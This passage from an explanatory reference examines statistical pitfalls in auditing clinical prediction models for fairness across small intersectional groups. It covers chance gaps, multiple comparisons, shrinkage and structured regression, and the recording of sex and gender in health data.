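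Their other objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Suppose that doctors overlook disease in 25 of 100 women who have it, and that researchers use the doctors' reports both to train a model and to test it. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will get a perfect score despite missing 25 sick women, while one that detects the disease in all 100 will appear to raise 25 false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues argued only that these data could not be used to determine whether the X-ray models were fair.

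In the later study *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided part of the label problem by testing the model CheXzero on 666 Stanford X-rays that radiologists had labeled directly. The difference in underdiagnosis between White men and Black women was larger for the model than for three radiologists who read the same images. For one condition, an enlargement of the central part of the chest, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁶.

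This p-value is not a credible measure of the evidence. If the 666 images had the same mix of patients as the full Stanford collection, only about 15 were of Black women, with or without the condition. The team probably applied the test to 1,000 bootstrap resamples as if each were a new observation. In that case, the p-value depends mostly on how many resamples they drew.

Sampling error matters much less in another of their comparisons, which had more than 25,000 X-rays in each group. Among women in the Boston collection, the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. But the labels came from reports and disease is less common in younger patients, so both of Bernhardt and colleagues' objections still apply.

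### Training a model for combined groups

If combined groups matter, taking them into account during training should help more than considering each attribute separately. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, using models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The data covered 160,016 visits from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital.

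The team compared ordinary training with marginal debiasing, which protects groups defined by one attribute, and intersectional debiasing, which protects groups defined by a combination of attributes. One method adjusted the predicted risks until they were well calibrated in every protected group. Another searched for models with good overall accuracy and a low false negative rate in the group where that rate was highest. The team repeated the comparison on 100 random splits of the data into training and test halves.

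| Average over combined groups | Ordinary training | Marginal debiasing | Intersectional debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, MIMIC-IV | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Calibration error, MIMIC-IV | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Calibration error, children's hospital | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |

In MIMIC-IV, the intersectional method identified 7 more of every 1,000 admitted patients than the marginal method did, averaged over the groups. The AUC hardly changed, but false alarms at the threshold used may have increased.

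The improvements were statistically significant, but the tests compared results across 100 splits of the same patients. The tests show that the intersectional method consistently performed better in these data. They are much weaker evidence that it would perform better for new patients, because repeated splitting adds no data from other patients.

The problem is most obvious in the smallest groups. At the children's hospital, intersectional debiasing lowered the false negative rate for American Indian and Alaska Native male patients from 13.4% to 10.3% (p = 0.02). But American Indian and Alaska Native patients of both sexes made up only 0.1% of the cohort, or about 22 visits. At the hospital's average admission rate, about four of those visits would have ended in admission. In MIMIC-IV, the false negative rate for White women fell from 16.1% to 15.3%, and this result is more reliable because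 they made up 31% of the cohort.

### Why combined gaps are always larger

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) describes a software toolkit for auditing clinical models by combined groups. Souligne and Subbian tested it on data from All of Us, an American research programme that deliberately recruits people whom medical studies often leave out. They audited a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery within six months of diagnosis. The model's sensitivity was 45% for White men, 78% for White women, 72% for Black men and 66% for Black women.

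In a second paper, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) audited a model that predicts strokes within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model already used a separate threshold for each subgroup to reduce disparities.

| Largest gap in sensitivity | By race | By gender | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
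| Glaucoma surgery | 8 points | 17 points | 33 points |
| Stroke | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 9.4 points |

When separate and combined analyses cover the same patients, the largest combined gap is always at least as large as the largest separate one. The sensitivity for women is an average of the sensitivities for Black women, White women and so on, so it lies between the highest and the lowest of them, and the same is true of every other group defined by a single characteristic. Souligne and Subbian conclude from larger combined gaps that separate analyses underestimate disparities, but an auditor should expect a larger combined gap from almost any model, fair or unfair.

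Groups quickly become tiny as attributes are added. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) audited a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, also using MIMIC-IV. They had retrained its final layers on equal numbers of patients from every combined group. The test data included 4,400 stays and 494 deaths. Five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance made 30 groups, with a median of five deaths per group.

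| Group | Deaths | Deaths flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 41 | 33 | 80.5% |
| Black women, Medicare | 18 | 17 | 94.4% |
| Black men, Medicare | 11 | 8 | 72.7% |
| Black women, other insurance | 5 | 2 | 40.0% |
| All White patients | 304 | 227 | 74.7% |
| White men, Medicare | 101 | 79 | 78.2% |
| White men, other insurance | 64 | 47 | 73.4% |
| White women, Medicare | 86 | 61 | 70.9% |
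| White women, other insurance | 41 | 28 | 68.3% |

(Medicare is the public insurance that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. "Other insurance" excludes Medicaid.)

Sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100% across the 30 groups. That range means very little, because some groups had only one death, so their sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate for Black women with other insurance is imprecise because it is based on five deaths (95% interval 12% to 77%). They cite the four large White groups as evidence that differences between large groups are also hidden in overall figures.

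### How large a gap does chance produce?

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 70% for everyone, and an auditor divides 100 cases equally among some number of groups. The average gap between the highest and lowest group is then:

| Groups | Cases in each | Average largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 7 points |
| 4 | 25 | 19 points |
| 10 | 10 | 43 points |
| 20 | 5 | 69 points |

Smaller groups give more variable estimates, and having more groups makes an extreme estimate more likely. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every common summary of differences between groups is biased upward, including the ratio of the highest value to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. An auditor who compares these summaries may therefore think a model is less fair by language than by age only because the data include more languages than age bands.

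The variance between groups is the easiest summary to correct. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' estimates. The correction subtracts an estimate of the part due to sampling:

corrected variance = Σ(sₖ − s̄)²/(K − 1) − (1/K) × Σ sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ

Here K is the number of groups, sₖ is the observed sensitivity in group k, nₖ is its number of cases, and s̄ is the average of the sensitivities. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

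In the table of four groups with 100 cases each, the observed variance between groups corresponds to a standard deviation of 23 points, and the correction barely changes it. The correction is less reliable when groups are tiny. If a model finds all three cases in a group, the formula gives that group a sampling variance of zero, just as the textbook interval showed no uncertainty for the 14 missed women. Dividing by nₖ − 1 instead of nₖ makes the estimates of sampling variance correct on average, but each one is still very rough.

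A bootstrap confidence interval for the variance requires another correction because each resample adds random variation to that already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups with identical true performance. The 95% bootstrap intervals for both the observed and the corrected variance never included the true value of zero.

The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both sources of variation. Within each resample, it replaces sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ with 2sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ − sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ², calculated from the resampled sensitivities. Its intervals included the true value in more than 99% of these simulations, and in 93% to 95% of simulations where performance did differ between groups.

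The choice of estimator can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to identify people earning over $50,000 in American census data, then measured how much its sensitivity varied by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences for both attributes, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

### Hundreds of possible comparisons

Testing more groups for significance also raises the chance of a false positive. If an auditor tests each of 30 groups at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Comparing every group with every other would take 435 tests.

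In the intensive care data, 17 of 18 deaths were flagged in one of the two groups of Black women and 2 of 5 in the other. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02 for this difference. This is weak evidence because the pair was picked out of 435 possible pairs for its striking contrast. It would be reasonable evidence if someone had planned the comparison before seeing the results.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A p-value must then be below 0.0017 for 30 tests, or about 0.0001 for 435. Holm's version, which Lett and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of 30 p-values with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

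Both methods make real gaps harder to detect, and small groups have little statistical power to begin with. An auditor can limit the loss of power by choosing a few comparisons in advance, on medical or historical grounds, and treating any other striking result as something to test on new patients.

Searching for the largest gap also tends to pick out small samples. Yang and colleagues compared underdiagnosis in men and women for 48 findings in a Spanish X-ray collection. The largest gap, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in 102 images, just above the team's minimum of 100. They give a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points, but with so few images the margin should be around 10 points or more in each direction.

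Kearns and colleagues warn against defining groups after seeing the results, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. They propose fixing the set of groups in advance. The set can be very large, as long as simple rules define the groups. When there are too many groups to list, an auditor can train a second model to predict, from the protected attributes alone, which patients with the condition the first model flagged. If the second model's predictions are better than chance on new data, they point to a group with unusually high or low sensitivity. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can be guaranteed to find such groups in every dataset, but ordinary learning methods worked on the real data they tried.

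They also weight each gap by the size of the group, which stops tiny groups from dominating an audit. Suppose overall sensitivity is 70%, and the model misses everyone in a group with 2% of the cases. Multiplying the 70-point gap by 2% gives 1.4 points. A group with 14% of the cases and a 10-point gap also gets 1.4 points, so a complete failure for the small group counts no more than a moderate gap for the larger one. Weighting makes the audit less sensitive to noise, but it also gives the least weight to the people a combined analysis is supposed to protect.

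### Which findings survive?

A rough check is to compare each observed gap with the average gap that chance would produce if every group had the same true sensitivity. The estimates for glaucoma and stroke assume that each group had cases in proportion to its size, and the stroke estimate also assumes a sensitivity near 50%.

| Groups compared | Observed largest gap | Average gap from chance |
|---|---|---|
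| Stroke, four groups by race and gender | 9 points | 12 points |
| Intensive care, four large White groups | 10 points | 11 points |
| Glaucoma surgery, four groups by race and gender | 33 points | 17 points |

The stroke gap is no larger than chance would produce with the 353 strokes in the test set. Souligne and Subbian reached a similar conclusion by shuffling the patients' group labels many times and comparing the disparities in the real data with those in the shuffled data. However, their test allowed differences of up to 10 points, so it was unlikely to flag a gap of 9.4 points.

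The stroke model's false positive rate did differ clearly between Black and White patients, by 10.1 percentage points, based on about 2,000 people who had no stroke. Grouping patients by gender as well as race raised the largest gap only to 10.3 points, so comparing patients by race alone showed almost all of the disparity.

The same paper's model for predicting bleeding in people who take certain antidepressants is harder to judge. The average disparity in missed cases exceeded the 10-point allowance in the shuffling test, but the intervals for the individual groups overlapped heavily, and some groups were very small. For example, 43 of the people taking citalopram, one of the drugs, were Asian, and at the overall rate about two of them would have had a bleed.

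In the intensive care audit, sensitivity varied slightly less among the four large White groups than it would on average by chance alone, and their corrected variance is zero. These groups therefore provide no evidence that the overall figure for White patients concealed real differences in sensitivity. It is still unclear whether the difference between the two groups of Black women is real.

The same data show a much better-supported gap between patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" and White patients, which an audit by ethnicity alone would have found. Among the groups of "Other" patients with published figures, the model flagged 109 of 112 deaths (97%), compared with 75% of deaths among White patients. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large with so many deaths. It may be partly a threshold effect, because patients in the "Other" category had a higher death rate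 (17%, against 10% for White patients) and more false alarms (28% against 21%).

The glaucoma result is the best evidence among these audits that combining race and gender can reveal a gap that separate analyses understate. Women's sensitivity was 33 points higher than men's among White patients but 6 points lower among Black patients, an interaction of 39 points. The 33-point gap is about twice the average gap expected from chance. If 18.7% of each group needed surgery, as in the whole cohort, the 95% interval for the 39-point interaction is roughly 8 to 70 points.

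Souligne and Subbian's shuffling test found no unfairness in the glaucoma model either, but this is not enough to dismiss the observed gap. The test uses error rates estimated from modelled probabilities, and its developers warn that its results shrink towards zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

The test data are a bigger concern. Souligne and Subbian describe the test set as 20% of a cohort of 3,880 people, which would be 776, but it had at least 835 entries. They duplicated some records to balance the data, probably before setting the test set aside. If so, some patients may appear in the test set more than once, or in both the training and test data. The interval of 8 to 70 points would then be too narrow, and only a test on new patients could show whether the model misses more than half of the White men who need surgery.

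## How can sensitivity be estimated in groups with few cases?

Groups defined by several characteristics at once are often small. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) set out to compare 32 groups defined by sex, race and age in a sample of 5,000 American hospital patients with diabetes. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people. There were even fewer cases, which in this study were patients who returned to hospital within 30 days. If one patient in ten returned, an auditor could expect fewer than one case among the six women.

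Auditors usually drop groups with few cases or merge them into a category such as "other". If they drop a group, they can't tell whether the model fails there, and merging can also hide a failure. For example, if a model finds 9 of 10 cases among Asian patients and 1 of 5 among American Indian patients, the merged sensitivity is 67%, which describes neither group. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson merged these two groups in an audit of a COVID-19 model, and later wrote in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) that the merged result was of little use.

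Several statistical methods keep small groups in an audit by borrowing information from larger ones. Each relies on an assumption about how the groups are alike.

### Pulling small groups towards the average

Suppose a model finds 2 of 5 cases in one group, as in the intensive care audit, and 80% of cases elsewhere. The group's observed sensitivity is 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 12% to 77%. An auditor who expects sensitivity to be fairly similar across groups will suspect chance explains much of the difference.

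Shrinkage builds that expectation into the estimate. The auditor adds imaginary cases to the real ones and assumes that the model finds them at the average rate. With 20 imaginary cases, of which the model finds 16, the estimate is

(16 + 2)/(20 + 5) = 72%

The 95% interval is now 53% to 87%, about half as wide as before. In Bayesian statistics, the imaginary cases are called the prior. Here the prior is centred on 80% and is equivalent to 20 cases.

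Using a prior worth 20 cases means assuming that true sensitivity varies between groups with a standard deviation of about 9 points. If that is right, shrinkage reduces the typical error for a group with five cases from 17 points to 8. Almost all of the improvement comes from the prior, since an auditor who ignored the five cases and reported the prior mean of 80% would have a typical error of 9 points.

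If the group really is unusual, shrinkage hides it. This is what the same prior does when the model finds 40% of the group's cases:

| Cases in the group | Cases found | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 72% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% |
| 100 | 40 | 47% |
| 500 | 200 | 42% |

Even if the model missed all five cases, the estimate would be 64%. Such an estimate could be misleading for the Kaiser Permanente HIV model. With a prior centred on the men's sensitivity of 46% and given the weight of 20 cases, the estimated sensitivity for women would be 27%, above the Wilson interval's upper limit of 22%.

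An auditor can let the data decide how strong the prior should be, an approach called empirical Bayes. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) use a version from survey statistics, the Fay–Herriot model, in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*:

estimate = γ × (the group's own result) + (1 − γ) × (a prediction from all groups)

γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own result, and σ² is the variance of the groups' true values around the prediction. A group with many cases has a small d, so γ is close to 1 and the estimate depends mostly on the group's own result. In the worked example, γ is 0.2.

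When there are few groups, σ² is hard to estimate. The corrected variance among the four large White groups in the intensive care audit was zero, so using it as σ² would give all four the same estimated sensitivity. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) shows the risk of such complete pooling in simulated trials with 15 subgroups. In one scenario, applying the overall treatment effect to every subgroup gave 95% intervals that contained the true effect 84% of the time on average, but only 19% of the time in the worst subgroup.

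Kawano and colleagues point out that a poor prediction does the most damage in small groups, because their estimates depend on it most. Their method was more accurate than estimating each group separately in tests on an AI benchmark and on people's ratings of chatbot conversations, where the true answers were known. They did not test it on clinical data.

### Predicting a group's result from its attributes

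A model's overall sensitivity may be a poor guide to its sensitivity in a particular group. If the model finds 90% of cases among White men, 70% among White women and 80% among Black men, a reasonable guess for Black women is 60%, assuming that the differences by sex and race can be added together.

Herlihy and colleagues build on this idea. They first calculate a separate estimate for each group, then fit a regression to those estimates:

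prediction = θ₀ + θ(race) + θ(age) + θ(sex) + θ(this group)

The last term in the regression applies to only one combination of race, age and sex, so the regression can reproduce any pattern of results. The regression also includes group averages of clinical variables, such as the number of previous hospital stays.

With a separate term for every group, an ordinary regression would just return the separate estimates. The method therefore penalises large coefficients, by choosing the θs that minimise

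Σ (prediction − separate estimate)²/(sampling variance) + λ × Σ|θ|

Each group keeps its own result when λ is zero, and all groups get the same weighted average when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose the λ that best predicts results in data held back from the fit. They also assume that sampling variance depends only on group size, because the variance estimated from a tiny group's own data can be zero.

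The penalty makes the estimates biased, so ordinary bootstrap intervals would be too narrow. To get better intervals, the team refits the regression with a penalty only on the terms that the first fit dropped. They then repeat the whole procedure on resampled residuals (the differences between the predictions and the separate estimates).

One study tested structured regression on 73,988 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. It drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and compared the estimates from each sample with the results in the full data, which it treated as the truth. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods, empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator, were all much more accurate than estimating each group separately. Structured regression tended to do best in groups of 25 or fewer, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in larger groups. The confidence intervals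 from structured regression contained the full-data value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 56% more cases, as if a group with five cases had eight. This was not enough to show whether sensitivity differed between groups in the diabetes data. Adding race, age and sex did not significantly improve predictions of the false negative rate (p = 0.47), and the intervals were wide for most groups. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples were too small to tell, and warn against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

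An auditor can also test whether the effects of race, age and sex on performance are additive, by comparing a regression with only their separate effects to one that includes interactions. In simulated data with a real interaction between age and race, the test detected it (p = 0.002). But the test was also significant (p < 0.001) in simulated data where performance depended only on patients' average number of diagnoses. Repeated measurements of the same person can produce misleading results too. In speech-recognition data, an interaction between race and gender was significant when the researchers treated 4,282 audio clips as independent, but not when they averaged the clips for each of the 105 speakers.

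Structured regression works badly when a failure is confined to one small combined group. In the invented audit of 200 cases near the start of this reference, the model detected 80% of cases among White men, 85% among Black men and 85% among White women. Adding the two 5-point differences to the figure for White men predicts 90% for Black women, but the model detected only 2 of their 10 cases. If the prediction were given the same weight as 20 cases, the estimate for Black women would be 67%, and an auditor might overlook the model's failure in that group.

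### Using the scores as well as the flags

When sensitivity is calculated, a case just below the threshold and one with a score near zero both count simply as missed. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use the scores themselves, fitting a statistical model to the scores of cases and non-cases, with effects for race, age and sex that the groups partly share. They then simulate many scores for each group from the fitted model. To estimate a group's sensitivity, an auditor would calculate the share of its simulated cases that score above the threshold.

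The sensitivity estimate can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the score distribution. Suppose that 80% of a group's cases score one unit above the threshold, while the other 20% have almost empty records and score six units below it. Their mean score is then 0.4 units below the threshold, and the standard deviation is 2.8. A normal distribution with those values puts only 44% of cases above the threshold, although the true sensitivity is 80%.

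Miller and colleagues check whether their evaluation model predicts scores held back from fitting better than a smoothed histogram of each group's own scores. If it does not, they recommend changing the model or estimating each group separately. In simulations where race and age interacted, an evaluation model without interactions had much larger errors than separate estimates, and the check detected this problem.

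Their method generally improved estimates of AUC, false positive rate and positive predictive value for small groups, including in a study of diabetes readmissions. Herlihy and colleagues tested it on data from the same source and got worse results, with intervals that missed the true value too often. But they ran it without terms for specific combinations of race, age and sex, which their own method included, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

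### A test that adapts to group size

An auditor who only wants to know whether the data show a gap in sensitivity can use the size-adaptive test that Ferrara and colleagues propose, which uses different calculations for large and small groups. The auditor counts the flagged and missed cases inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the Wald test, a standard large-sample test, is adequate. Otherwise, the auditor adds one to each count as a weak prior, draws thousands of plausible pairs of sensitivities, and checks whether the middle 95% of the differences include zero.

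The Kaiser validation needs the second calculation because the model flagged none of the 14 female cases. The interval for the gap in sensitivity between men and women is about 22 to 55 percentage points, close to the 22 to 58 points from Newcombe's method.

In very small groups, however, the choice of prior can decide the result. Suppose a model finds 2 of 5 cases in one group and 400 of 500 elsewhere. The size-adaptive test gives an interval of about 2 to 68 percentage points for the gap, so it reports a violation. The shrinkage estimate for the small group is 72%, with an interval that includes the 80% found elsewhere. The results differ because the size-adaptive test assumes almost nothing about the group in advance, while shrinkage assumes that the group is probably like the others.

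Even if a model's true sensitivity were 80% in every group, in a group with five cases it would find two or fewer of them about 6% of the time. An audit of many small groups therefore needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes the smallest gap detectable in a group of a given size as a resolution limit. If a group has five cases and sensitivity is 80% elsewhere, the test reports a violation only if the model misses at least three of the five.

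### When treatment prevents the outcome

Once clinics act on a model's flags, successful treatment can lower the model's measured sensitivity. Suppose an HIV model flags 10 of 20 women who would acquire HIV without PrEP, and the drug prevents infection in 8 of those 10. Twelve women then acquire HIV, 2 of whom the model flagged. Its measured sensitivity is 17%, but would have been 50% if none of the women had taken PrEP.

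Wastvedt and colleagues estimate what the false negative rate would have been if nobody had received treatment. Their earlier method uses only untreated patients and gives more weight to those who resemble treated ones. If half the patients of a certain kind received treatment, each untreated patient of that kind counts twice. This leaves very little data in a small group, because the auditor can use only that group's untreated cases.

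Their newer method starts from the rate in the whole population:

group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed cases)/(group's share of all cases)

If the model misses 30% of all cases, and a group has 2% of all cases but 3% of the missed ones, the group's false negative rate is 1.5 times the overall rate, or 45%. The method estimates the two shares from each patient's predicted risk without treatment instead of observed outcomes, so a patient with a 20% risk counts as a fifth of a case. Patients who had neither the outcome nor treatment can therefore contribute to the estimates.

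This also requires assuming that patients with the same recorded information have the same untreated risk, whatever their group. Wastvedt and colleagues found in simulations that violating this assumption did little harm. It is still questionable for HIV, because a woman's risk may depend on a partner about whom her record contains nothing. If her record suggests low risk, the method will count her as too small a fraction of a case, just as the original model underestimated her risk.

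They applied the method to a model that helped decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital in the American Midwest. The outcome was readmission or death within 30 days. Of the 3,649 patients evaluated, 1.5% (about 55) were American Indian or Alaska Native. The older method gave this group a false negative rate of 100% and could not produce an interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%.

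The method did make the interval much narrower for Black patients, a larger group, although only 11 of them were missed cases. The team had also hoped to use the records of 8,449 other patients to learn which kinds of people belonged to each group. Their software checked how well those records matched the evaluation data and gave them a weight of 0.4%, so they contributed almost nothing.

### Artificial patients

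In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) enlarge small groups with artificial patients. They train a generative model on the real test data, use it to create many more patients in each group, and run the prediction model on them. The artificial patients add no new observations, but the generative model may have learned patterns from the whole dataset that also hold in the small group.

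For groups defined by two attributes, this reduced the average error in estimated performance from 20.3 with the real test data alone to 11.9. The team left out combinations with fewer than 100 people, and most of its results concern accuracy rather than sensitivity.

The choice of generator can matter more than the size of the group. van Breugel and colleagues compared three generators on census data with five racial groups:

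| Group's share of the data | Error with CTGAN, points | Error with a normalising flow, points | Error with TVAE, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 | 16 | 26 |
| 9% | 18 | 26 | 35 |
| 3% | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| 1% | 1 | 27 | 33 |
| 1% | 1 | 26 | 38 |

CTGAN, the generator they recommend, was the best of the three in every group, but its estimate was still off by 18 points for the second-largest group. It also produced the data that most resembled the real data overall, so an auditor can use overall resemblance to choose a generator. That resemblance is weaker evidence about a small group, because most of the data come from the majority.

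The team estimates uncertainty by training several generators on the same test data and measuring how much their results differ. In five datasets, the resulting intervals contained the true value more often than bootstrap intervals did. But generators trained on the same five cases can all make the same mistake, so agreement between them does not guarantee an accurate estimate. For groups of fewer than 10 people, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the team advises collecting more data for groups this small.

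### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main assumption | What the auditor gets | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Groups vary around a common average | An estimate for each group | Makes an unusual group look normal |
| Structured regression | Effects of race, age and sex mostly add up | Estimates, intervals and a test for interactions | Hides a failure in one combination |
| Model-based metrics | Scores follow a chosen distribution | Any measure that depends on scores | Wrong distribution, or intervals that are too narrow |
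| Size-adaptive test | A weak prior is suitable for tiny groups | A verdict and an interval for the gap | The prior decides the verdict |
| Rates without treatment | Records capture differences in risk between groups | Error rates as if nobody had been treated | Misses unrecorded risk |
| Artificial patients | The generator has learned what the group is like | A larger test set | Generator errors that look like findings |

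For a broad audit of many groups, structured regression has the best evidence, and simple empirical Bayes is nearly as accurate. Neither should replace the raw counts. Shrinkage makes gaps between groups smaller. This partly corrects the largest observed gap, which tends to be overestimated, but it can also understate a real gap. In the worked example, it reduced a gap of 40 points to 8. Miller and colleagues add that estimates which share information are correlated, so an auditor can't calculate the uncertainty of a gap as if the two estimates were independent.

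### When only more cases will do

An auditor can check how much an estimate depends on its assumptions by changing the prior. If a model finds 2 of a group's 5 cases and sensitivity averages 80% in the other groups, a prior worth 5 cases gives an estimate of 60%, one worth 20 gives 72%, and one worth 50 gives 76%. If clinicians have set 70% as the lowest acceptable sensitivity, the choice of prior determines whether the model passes, so the auditor needs more real cases. More real cases are also needed when there is a specific reason to expect a group to differ from the others, as there was for women in the HIV models, because borrowing from the other groups assumes that it doesn't.

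Measuring a sensitivity near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 cases. The Kaiser validation recorded 14 cases among women in three years, so one health system of that size would need about 21 years to record enough. Seven such systems could record enough in three years. Pooling sites is usually better than pooling years, since medical practice, record-keeping and the model are likely to change over two decades. The cases exist, since more than 7,000 American women received an HIV diagnosis in 2022.

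Hospitals can pool their results without exchanging patient records. For each group, a hospital can report how many cases it had and how many of those the model flagged at an agreed threshold. However, adding up these counts can be misleading. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases in both Black and White patients at one hospital, and 40% in both at another. If 90 of 100 White cases come from the first hospital and 90 of 100 Black cases come from the second, the pooled sensitivities are 76% for White patients and 44% for Black patients. This 32-point gap arises because the two groups mostly went to different hospitals, not because sensitivity differed between them within either hospital. Auditors should compare the groups within each hospital first, then combine the differences.

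Even very large datasets can have too few cases in narrowly defined subgroups. Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, combined MIMIC-IV with records from 208 other American hospitals, about 253,000 intensive care admissions in total, and tested whether two models for predicting death had different AUCs in each of 158 subgroups. The difference was clearly above a preset minimum in nine subgroups, but only one of those, cardiac patients as a whole, was large enough for adequate statistical power. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest score on Bonsu's index of vulnerability, but there were too few of them to confirm the result.

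Adding cases also does not correct bias in how cases are selected. Kawano and colleagues showed this in chatbot conversations by sampling, at about twice the rate of other answers, the answers that users had rejected. As the sample grew, the bias in estimated satisfaction persisted and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A hospital network that records cases mainly among women who already visit sexual health clinics would have the same problem, because a model could detect most cases in those women and still miss cases in other women.

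## Which categories should an audit use, and who is left out?

More cases help an audit only if the records show which group each case belongs to, and often they don't, because the patient's label is wrong or missing. For a few attributes, recording a label could put the patient in danger.

### What an M or an F records

Most health records list sex as M or F. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, point out that the letter may stand for sex assigned at birth, the sex on legal documents, or gender identity (a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither). Before records had a separate field for gender identity, many transgender patients may have changed the letter so that staff would treat them with respect. How easily they could do so depended on local rules, so an F may mean different things at different hospitals.

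Many record systems now have separate fields for gender identity and sex assigned at birth, but these are mostly empty. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million adults at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston. All had a legal sex on record, but only 20% had a gender identity or a sex assigned at birth recorded. Gender identity was on record for 25% of nearly 50,000 unplanned admissions at Rush University Medical Center, and for 0.8% of nearly 400,000 primary care patients in Ontario.

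The Massachusetts HIV study included one health system that recorded gender in detail and one that did not. At Fenway Health, about 2,200 patients (6.5%) were transgender or gender non-conforming. Atrius Health, where Krakower and colleagues developed the model, recorded gender only as male or female. The team tried to compensate by including diagnosis codes associated with transgender status, but these codes identify only patients who were given one during their care. Nobody can tell from the Atrius data how many of the 150 people with new HIV diagnoses were transgender.

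Albert and Delano describe three common mistakes with sex and gender data. Researchers fail to find out what the sex field means ("sex confusion"), assume that sex assigned at birth is the variable that matters ("sex obsession"), or record sex and then discuss gender ("sex/gender slippage"). HIV models are one of their main examples. The Kaiser Permanente HIV model used recorded sex as a predictor, and being male was among its six most predictive features. The model found no cases among "females", who were presumably patients with an F on record. The Kaiser team could not assess sensitivity by gender identity because too few transgender patients were diagnosed with HIV.

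With so few cases, the way sex is recorded for just two patients can change the result. If two of the 32 people whom the Kaiser model found were transgender women recorded as male, its sensitivity for women would be 2 of 16, or 13%, instead of zero.

Albert and Delano's example of a better model is less convincing. They praise 2016 work by Krakower's team for avoiding a binary sex variable, and suggest that this was possible because the data came from Fenway. But a conference report by NATAP, an HIV information service, describes results from Atrius patients and only a plan to test the algorithm at Fenway. The appendix to the team's 2019 paper lists "sex or gender" as a single predictor.

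### Why "men" is a poor category for HIV risk

Even a perfectly accurate M would not be a good category for auditing an HIV model. The Kaiser model relied on MSM status, which is "no" for most men as well as for every woman. Suppose that 60 of the 69 male cases were MSM, and that all 32 cases the model found were among them:

| | Cases | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSM | 60 | 32 | 53% |
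| Other men | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Women | 14 | 0 | 0% |

In this invented split, the model fails for everyone except MSM. An audit by sex would report a sensitivity of 46% for men and would not show the failure among the nine other men. The real model may have done better for heterosexual men, because some of its other predictors, such as prescriptions for erectile dysfunction, also apply to them.

Splitting men this way requires a record of whom they have sex with, which Atrius did not have. Where a record exists, it depends on what men have told their doctors, so "other men" will include some MSM who have not disclosed this. An auditor should still report the three groups separately and note how the clinic learned who was MSM.

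HIV risk also depends on anatomy, hormones and sexual practices, which an M or F in a patient's record doesn't reliably indicate. Albert and Delano recommend recording which organs a patient has and whether they take hormones, and using those variables where they are medically relevant.

### Attributes that are dangerous to record

*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) argues that most fairness methods assume an auditor can see who belongs to each group. Sexual orientation and gender identity are often missing from data, and may be impossible to measure fully. Recording them can also harm people, who may lose their jobs or face violence if they are exposed, and some countries criminalize homosexuality.

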